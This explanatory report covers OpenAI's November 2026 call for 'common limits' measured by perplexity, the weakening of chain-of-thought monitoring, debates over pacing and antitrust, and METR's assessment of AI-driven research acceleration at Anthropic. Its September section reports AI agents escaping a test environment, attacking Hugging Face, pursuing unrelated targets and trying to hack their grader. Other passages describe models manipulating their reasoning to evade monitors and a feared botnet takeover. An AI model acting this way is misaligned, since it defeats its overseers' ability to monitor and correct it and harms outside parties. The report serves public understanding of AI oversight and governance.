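# The events around OpenAI's November 2026 call for shared limits on AI development

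## What OpenAI's chief scientist asked for, and the ideas needed to follow the story

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, asked rival developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a measure for such limits, based on how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own scores on it. Four other things happened within weeks of the call: a report that AI was speeding up research at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a set of lawsuits over AI development, Anthropic's stock market listing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician working with AI. Any of these could have prompted the essay or changed how people read it, but those two claims need different evidence.

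Pachocki wanted a slowdown before any of the November events. On 6 September, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. So the November events can at most help explain why he proposed a specific measure, with numbers, when he did, not why he wanted limits.

Pachocki calls the thresholds "common limits". Each would combine a value on a measure that all labs can track with a concrete achievement that would allow them to go past it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he gives one example of such an achievement, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which is the technique OpenAI has mainly relied on to check how its models behave. A second limit would follow the first, and so on. Labs would also agree on shared ways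 of testing models and looking for flaws in each other's safety arguments. The proposal is not yet a rule that a company could sign. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify where the first limit should sit or when it should take effect.

### The people and organisations

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay on the day it appeared and, as Stanciuc reported, called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman as saying he also hoped the field would agree to common limits, so the company's leadership supported the proposal.

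OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written his own essay on pacing the frontier, and Pachocki linked to it when he wrote that shared safety measures were urgent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered Pachocki directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gave Anthropic's equivalent scores and weighed the merits of the measure.

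METR is a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates what frontier models can do. It wrote a report on Anthropic and then analysed the figures Pachocki released.

### Tokens, pretraining and perplexity

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Labs train the model in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses the most data. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it, engineers start with a model whose internal settings are random and give it a sequence of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A formula scores the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program adjusts the settings to make the actual text more likely. After enough rounds, the model has learned patterns that help it predict text it wasn't trained on. In an interview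 with *Nature*, reported by The Decoder, Pachocki described the result as a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality.

The score is the pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second, and so on:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss". Lower is better for both, and because each can be calculated from the other, people in the field often use the names interchangeably.

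Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, then "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and e to the power 1.386 is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

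OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the oldest model on its chart, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.69 and 2.14, the number of equally likely tokens each model was in effect choosing among.

The published numbers are logarithms, and Raschka identifies them as natural logs. If they were base-2 logs, a score of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of only 1.99. Press accounts were imprecise about the unit. Stanciuc, for example, called the 0.99 a perplexity score, but perplexity cannot fall below 1, because no probability exceeds 1 and the loss therefore cannot fall below 0.

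The drop between an early chatbot and a system doing new mathematics is only 0.23, partly because the scale averages over every token and many tokens are easy to predict. The change can also be measured through compression, which is how Pachocki frames the whole subject. He says that training a predictor of text is training a compressor of it. A good predictor can store a text in few bits because it only has to record where the text departs from what it expected. Greene explains that the number of bits a token takes is minus the base-2 log of its probability. By that arithmetic, a thousand tokens of OpenAI's test text would take about 1,430 bits to store using GPT-3.5 and about 1,100 using the newer model, nearly a quarter less.

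The test text must be "held out" (kept out of training), or a model could score well by having memorised it. OpenAI used material from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models on the chart in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Scores on code do not carry over to novels or news reports, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others.

### What the score leaves out

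Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In this stage, the lab rewards a model for outputs that score well on tasks. Kaplan says this teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so it can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz welcomed the measure but thought it missed "at least half the picture" because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

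Losses are also hard to compare between companies because each lab splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one lab's model treats a word as a single token and predicts it with probability 1/4. Its loss on the word is 1.386 and its perplexity is 4. A second lab's model splits the same word into two tokens and predicts each with probability 1/2. Its chance of getting the whole word right is also 1/4, so it is no better, yet its average loss per token is 0.693 and its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim pointed out on the day of the essay that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. In principle, the labs could easily fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would have to agree on that method and on a common test text.

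### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Pachocki would require an achievement in oversight before labs pass a limit. The underlying problem is alignment, which he describes as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so they have to rely on observation and need something to observe.

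Current models usually write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's behaviour by reading that text, for instance to catch a plan to cheat on a task. To the extent that this works, it is because the lab rewards only the outcome of the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to disguise what it writes. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, chiefly to protect it from this kind of training pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, including Mikulik, recommended monitoring as an addition to other safety methods and warned that later changes in how labs build models might make it impossible.

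By September 2026 OpenAI's own tests showed that its ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning was weakening. Pachocki gave several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and the lab has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

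Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave some evidence for this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published twelve days before the November essay. They could not measure monitorability directly, so they tracked two stand-ins: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity after pretraining improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over what the chain contains. The team called both stand-ins imperfect but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

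That finding connects the two halves of the proposal. If better pretraining lets models do more of their thinking without showing it, then a falling perplexity score indicates both that models are becoming more capable and that the main monitoring tool is becoming less effective. It is therefore fairly natural to set a limit in terms of perplexity and to require a replacement for that tool before models pass it.

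### Recursive self-improvement and pacing

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build more capable ones in turn, with little human work. The worry is partly about how fast this would happen and partly about whether humans would still be in control. Pachocki expected, based on internal results, that the current rate of progress could continue into such a process. He had directed OpenAI's research towards it because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he said in the same essay that this did not make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole. Kaplan took a compatible position for Anthropic, saying that the field must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

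A company that thinks the race is unwise but expects to fall behind if it slows down alone has a reason to want everyone to slow down together. Pacing means deliberately slowing or staging the development of more capable models, usually by agreement among labs or by law. In September, Pachocki wanted widely mandated "safety bars" for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies might enforce. Under the November version, developers themselves would make commitments, and Kaplan read it as something each lab could adopt individually.

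Common limits, which restrict how capable a model may be regardless of what went into making it, are one way to pace AI development. Governments or labs could instead cap the computing power used in development or require a delay before deployment. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, preferred both of those to any limit on capability because, he argued, labs would keep accumulating better training methods while it held them back. A perplexity measure appealed to Pachocki because it would apply no matter how much of the development work AI had done.

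### The events in order

Anthropic's stock market listing fell within weeks of the essay. The other main events ran as follows.

- 5 November: METR reports that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.
- 10 November: OpenAI researchers publish their study of what weakens chain-of-thought monitoring.
- 12 to 17 November: California and nonprofit groups sue over AI development.
- 20 November: an Anthropic mathematician and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859.
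- 22 November: Pachocki publishes *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Altman endorses it.
- 24 November: Cotra and Denain publish METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures.
- 30 November to 4 December: OpenAI and Anthropic follow up, with Kaplan's reply appearing on the last of these days.

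## The argument over slowing AI development, September to mid-November 2026

By the time Pachocki proposed common limits, people inside the frontier labs had been arguing publicly for four months about how to slow AI development. In July more than a thousand lab employees, including Pachocki, asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. In September Pachocki and Amodei each published an essay calling for a slowdown. Nobody had settled what the labs should measure, or whether competitors could legally agree to slow down.

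### The employees' letter

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July on the open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies. The number of signers later reached 1,171. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers wrote that if the companies were right, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and industry, government and society might need to buy time. But each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require.

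The signers asked for the means to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself. They didn't say which tools they wanted or what would justify using them. Leaving this open probably helped the letter attract senior people from rival companies. Pachocki, Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google.

Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that competition between countries would keep shrinking the margin for error. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Pachocki's November proposal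 came close to what Schulman asked for.

### "An Alien Mind"

Some weeks before Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models in response. OpenAI later published an account of a September pause as well. When *An Alien Mind* came out, the company had also just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules.

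On the same Sunday as the essay, OpenAI published figures on how far AI was speeding up its research. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It admitted that it didn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned models.

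Kahn described the 3.1 figure as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI's wording refers to effort. An agent can work for a day and produce nothing useful, so the figure is a much better measure of how heavily OpenAI relied on agents than of how much they sped up its progress.

Pachocki wrote in his essay that this worried him because he thought neither of the two main methods labs use to train a model to behave well was dependable. The first is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered the kinds of situation the model later encounters. In the Hugging Face attack, Pachocki wrote, the agents respected the boundary against tricking people into helping them, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second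 method is to use pretraining data to steer a model towards well-behaved patterns of thought. But later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend those patterns until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

Since he fully trusted neither method, he thought a lab's ability to check its methods by observation was arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI mainly did this through chain-of-thought monitoring, which was getting weaker. He hoped to strengthen it, for instance by combining it with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal workings. Still, he expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. The oversight condition in his November proposal follows fairly directly from that expectation.

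He also said the best case he could see for going fast was defence. Models were becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he saw a narrow window to secure critical infrastructure with the best ones available. Later, defenders would need powerful aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time. He didn't think this excused recklessness, and he called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd.

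He proposed steering the research towards better alignment and monitoring, and coordinating to slow down where necessary. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety bars. These bars would grow out of policies the companies had already written, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous its capabilities are. In the meantime OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He didn't say how OpenAI would decide that this was needed. He gave no measure for the shared bars until November, and even then he didn't say what level to set them at.

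Three days after the essay, a Chinese commentator attacked its mixture of speed and restraint in 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' theory scare us"). The commentator objected that Pachocki admitted monitoring was failing and then proposed to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, which would mean using one system nobody understands to make sense of another. The commentator also predicted that OpenAI would keep going as fast as it could, and that the general slowdown Pachocki also supported wouldn't happen. The commentator argued that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down, and that international standards and outside audits would turn the leaders' position into law. China should therefore, in the commentator's view, keep its own pace and treat safety as a capability to build.

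The point about the automated researcher has some merit. Pachocki answered that people would work alongside it and build up the safety case for each more capable system in turn, but that still requires a reliable way to check what it produces. The complaint about catching up depends on the kind of slowdown. A limit on how fast everyone may improve would preserve the gap between leaders and followers, while a ceiling on capability, like the common limits Pachocki proposed in November, would stop the leaders first and let the followers catch up. Chinese labs would have less reason to object to a ceiling, provided they had a say in setting it and trusted American labs to stay under it.

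### Amodei's three steps

Within a week, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to Pachocki's essay as evidence that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. Amodei now wanted a slower pace for two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other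 companies, including his own, so he didn't treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone.

He also said he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause, such as those in 2023, because he thought labs would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought, alignment researchers could learn a lot from studying the models they had. If pacing bought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and labs spent it on alignment, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He said explicitly that pacing didn't mean halting training.

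The first of Amodei's three steps was for each frontier lab to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts from organisations such as METR with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of Anthropic's rivals.

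Next, frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, the US and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible, taking into account how hard it would be to verify compliance. The steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

Anthropic could carry out only the first step by itself. Amodei outlined the second step without giving a figure for the permitted rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. At the end of November, he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which returned to what governments should require.

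The first step also matters for Pachocki's proposal, because a lab measures its models' perplexity on its own computers and could understate a model's progress or not disclose the model. Promises to stay within a limit would be much more credible if an outsider could monitor the training.

### Who sets the pace, and what they measure

Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. It had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. (Altman decided not to list OpenAI in 2026.) Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and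 he thought people who took Amodei's warnings seriously should stop entrusting him with so much power.

This objection is about incentives, and it holds even if Amodei is sincere. A leading company can benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. The objection applies only weakly to embedded evaluators, who would mostly constrain the company that let them in. It applies more strongly to limits that labs negotiate among themselves, and so to those that Pachocki later asked developers to adopt.

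Altman also said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Stanciuc noted that Pachocki had taken the same position. It is a sensible minimum standard, and it fits OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling on its own. But it doesn't help with the problem in the employees' letter. A lab that holds back while its rivals carry on may make its own models safer, but its rivals will then build the most capable ones.

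To slow down together, labs would need a way to tell how far along each of them was. In September, Anthropic made an early attempt to provide one by proposing three public measurements, which covered the share of AI research that AI itself does, the oversight of AI agents, and how labs allocate their computing power.

All three describe what goes on inside a lab, which is useful if the main worry is recursive self-improvement. A rising share of AI research done by AI would be a fairly direct warning sign, but that share is hard to define. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays was a roughly similar measurement, and even a careful reporter mistook effort for output. Another lab could count the hours its agents ran, the code they wrote or the experiments they completed, and get a very different number from the same work. Oversight of agents is even harder to measure on one scale, because a lab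 could review every action superficially or a small sample thoroughly.

Perplexity is precisely defined and is a property of the model itself, so two labs testing the same model should get the same result once labs have agreed on a common test. But it does not show whether anyone is supervising the agents that the model powers. A lab could report an excellent record on Anthropic's oversight measure while breaking a perplexity limit, or the reverse, so the two proposals could be used together.

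### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint slowdown could closely resemble one. On 18 September, less than a week after reports of Amodei's essay appeared, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

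That theory is ambitious, since executives can hold the same opinion without having made an agreement. But it shows how awkward the labs' position was. If Altman praised Amodei's proposal in public, a plaintiff could present the praise as acceptance of an offer, and would have a better case if the two companies then met to work out the details.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different activities. A lab can improve its monitoring, publish its test results or delay its own model without anyone's permission. The legal risk rises when several labs jointly decide how capable their products may become, and a waiver would matter most for that part of pacing.

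Pachocki's common limits come close to that line. A lab that adopted a limit on its own, as Kaplan envisaged, would be safer than one that negotiated a limit with its rivals. But the proposal also calls for shared tests and a common threshold, which labs probably could not set without talking to each other. A limit set by law would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be following a government rule.

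In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes antitrust experts' views on an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help, since regulators could use it to tell labs which conversations the government did not plan to challenge. It would offer less protection against private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers, who can sue regardless of the regulators' views.

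### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September US President Donald Trump brought together the heads of the major AI companies, though not to slow AI development, and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (Musk's company) and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for machines far smarter than people, and he had instructed government agencies to use it too.

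The commitments were voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised them as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight, with auditors from both inside and outside the company. The companies also promised to guard against AI systems gaining unauthorised access to computers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise was particularly relevant after the Hugging Face attack. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the industry needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

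Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. But at the same event, Trump backed rapidly expanding data centres despite nearby residents' concerns. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

That summary is harsh, since the document provides for outside audits, but it is right about the direction. Controls, audits and board scrutiny all concern how well a company checks its own work. A lab could do all of that conscientiously and still train more capable models as fast as its computers allowed. Altman later cited the accord in support of discussing perplexity. It does offer some support, because six competitors had accepted, at least on paper, that outsiders should examine their safety practices,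 and an auditor could reasonably ask to see a perplexity score. But agreeing to show an auditor a score is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop at a particular score.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although both companies had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

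## 5 November: METR reports that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Amodei wrote in September that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. On 5 November METR published an outside investigation into whether this was true at his company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

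### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic also provided metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's scores.

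*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore mostly analysed numbers that Anthropic had produced, and any mistake or bias in those numbers could carry over into METR's conclusions.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for using its models, most of which METR spent on analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic while the organisations were in contact, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism,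 even if the company doesn't pay it.

METR's record suggests that it was willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. The autumn investigation examined that possibility.

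Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

### How METR measured the speed-up

To measure progress, METR needed a score for each model's capability. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind combine results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time, so a model gets a high score by doing well on tests that most other models find difficult. Once models from different dates have scores on the same scale, the speed-up is a ratio of two slopes:

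speed-up = (AECI points gained per year since October 2025) / (AECI points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong who redrew METR's graph in several ways, puts the slope since October 2025 at about 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, so a year at the new pace would add about 14 more points than a year at the old one.

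At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic makes in twelve months the progress that would once have taken it almost 23 months. METR also analysed the scores in other reasonable ways and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that progress was "around twice" the earlier rate. It said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

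| Estimate | Speed-up | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 unsurprising) | about 24 (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval is narrower than the range from other analyses because it only covers uncertainty within one method of calculation. The wider range probably better reflects how much uncertainty the public scores leave. At 1.1, Anthropic would have gained about a month of progress in a year, which hardly anyone would have noticed, while at 2.9 it would have gained almost two years.

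The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case the old pace was faster than it looked and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case scores from other labs are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models on its own index gained 14 points a year. That is close to the roughly 15 points a year implied for Anthropic before October 2025, which suggests that Anthropic's starting pace wasn't unusually slow. The evidence is only mild because the two indexes may not use the same scale.

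#### A jump or a faster climb

The scores could also have risen because Anthropic moved to a larger model, which would be less worrying. Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, scored far above the models before it. A single big gain from that move would make a line drawn through the scores look steeper even if the underlying pace had not changed, so it would be weak evidence about whether AI was speeding up research.

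Mowshowitz thinks that account is defensible if you look only at publicly released models, but that the unreleased ones METR plotted rule it out. Their scores kept climbing quickly after the jump. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had published the earlier figure with its latest Haiku model.

dprkay suspected that both things had happened. In dprkay's version, Mythos brought a substantial jump, and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. That fits the data quite well and still falls inside METR's confidence interval. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart from them, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. They may be different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the graph contains less independent evidence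 than the number of points suggests.

#### What the scores cover

AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a correct answer. METR was uncertain how closely this tracks capability in messier work. Press summaries tended to drop the qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story, told readers that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. (The headline also shows that the press was connecting the report with the debate over pacing from the first day.)

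Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right. A saturated test can't distinguish a good model from a much better one, so the newest scores are the least certain, and the recent slope depends on them. METR had a similar problem with its own tests of publicly available models. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

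### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, came from AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

The main estimate is a speed-up of 1.9, an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. If the guess is right and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Over a year, the full speed-up adds nearly eleven months of progress at the old rate, and AI's part adds nearly nine. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the old one, and if it were 3, to 2.6 times.

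The nine-month figure is probably too high for the preceding year as a whole, because the 80% refers to the acceleration in the autumn of 2026. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, when AI was less capable.

There is much less public evidence for the 80% figure than for the 1.9-fold figure. The AECI scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stressed that METR had cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Ruling out faster growth in computing power removes one major alternative, but better ideas from human researchers would also speed up progress. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

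### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In the opening paragraph, METR wrote that it had been able to share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

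METR included a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The table listed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible. If a lab has found a much better way to train models, competitors could work out where to look from even a graph of how much it gained and when. Publishing information that helps others speed up would also be inconsistent with Anthropic's recent request that the whole field slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

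In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the business writer Markus Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". Brinsa's more specific criticism was of an earlier risk report, which Anthropic published in August. Anthropic said in that report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

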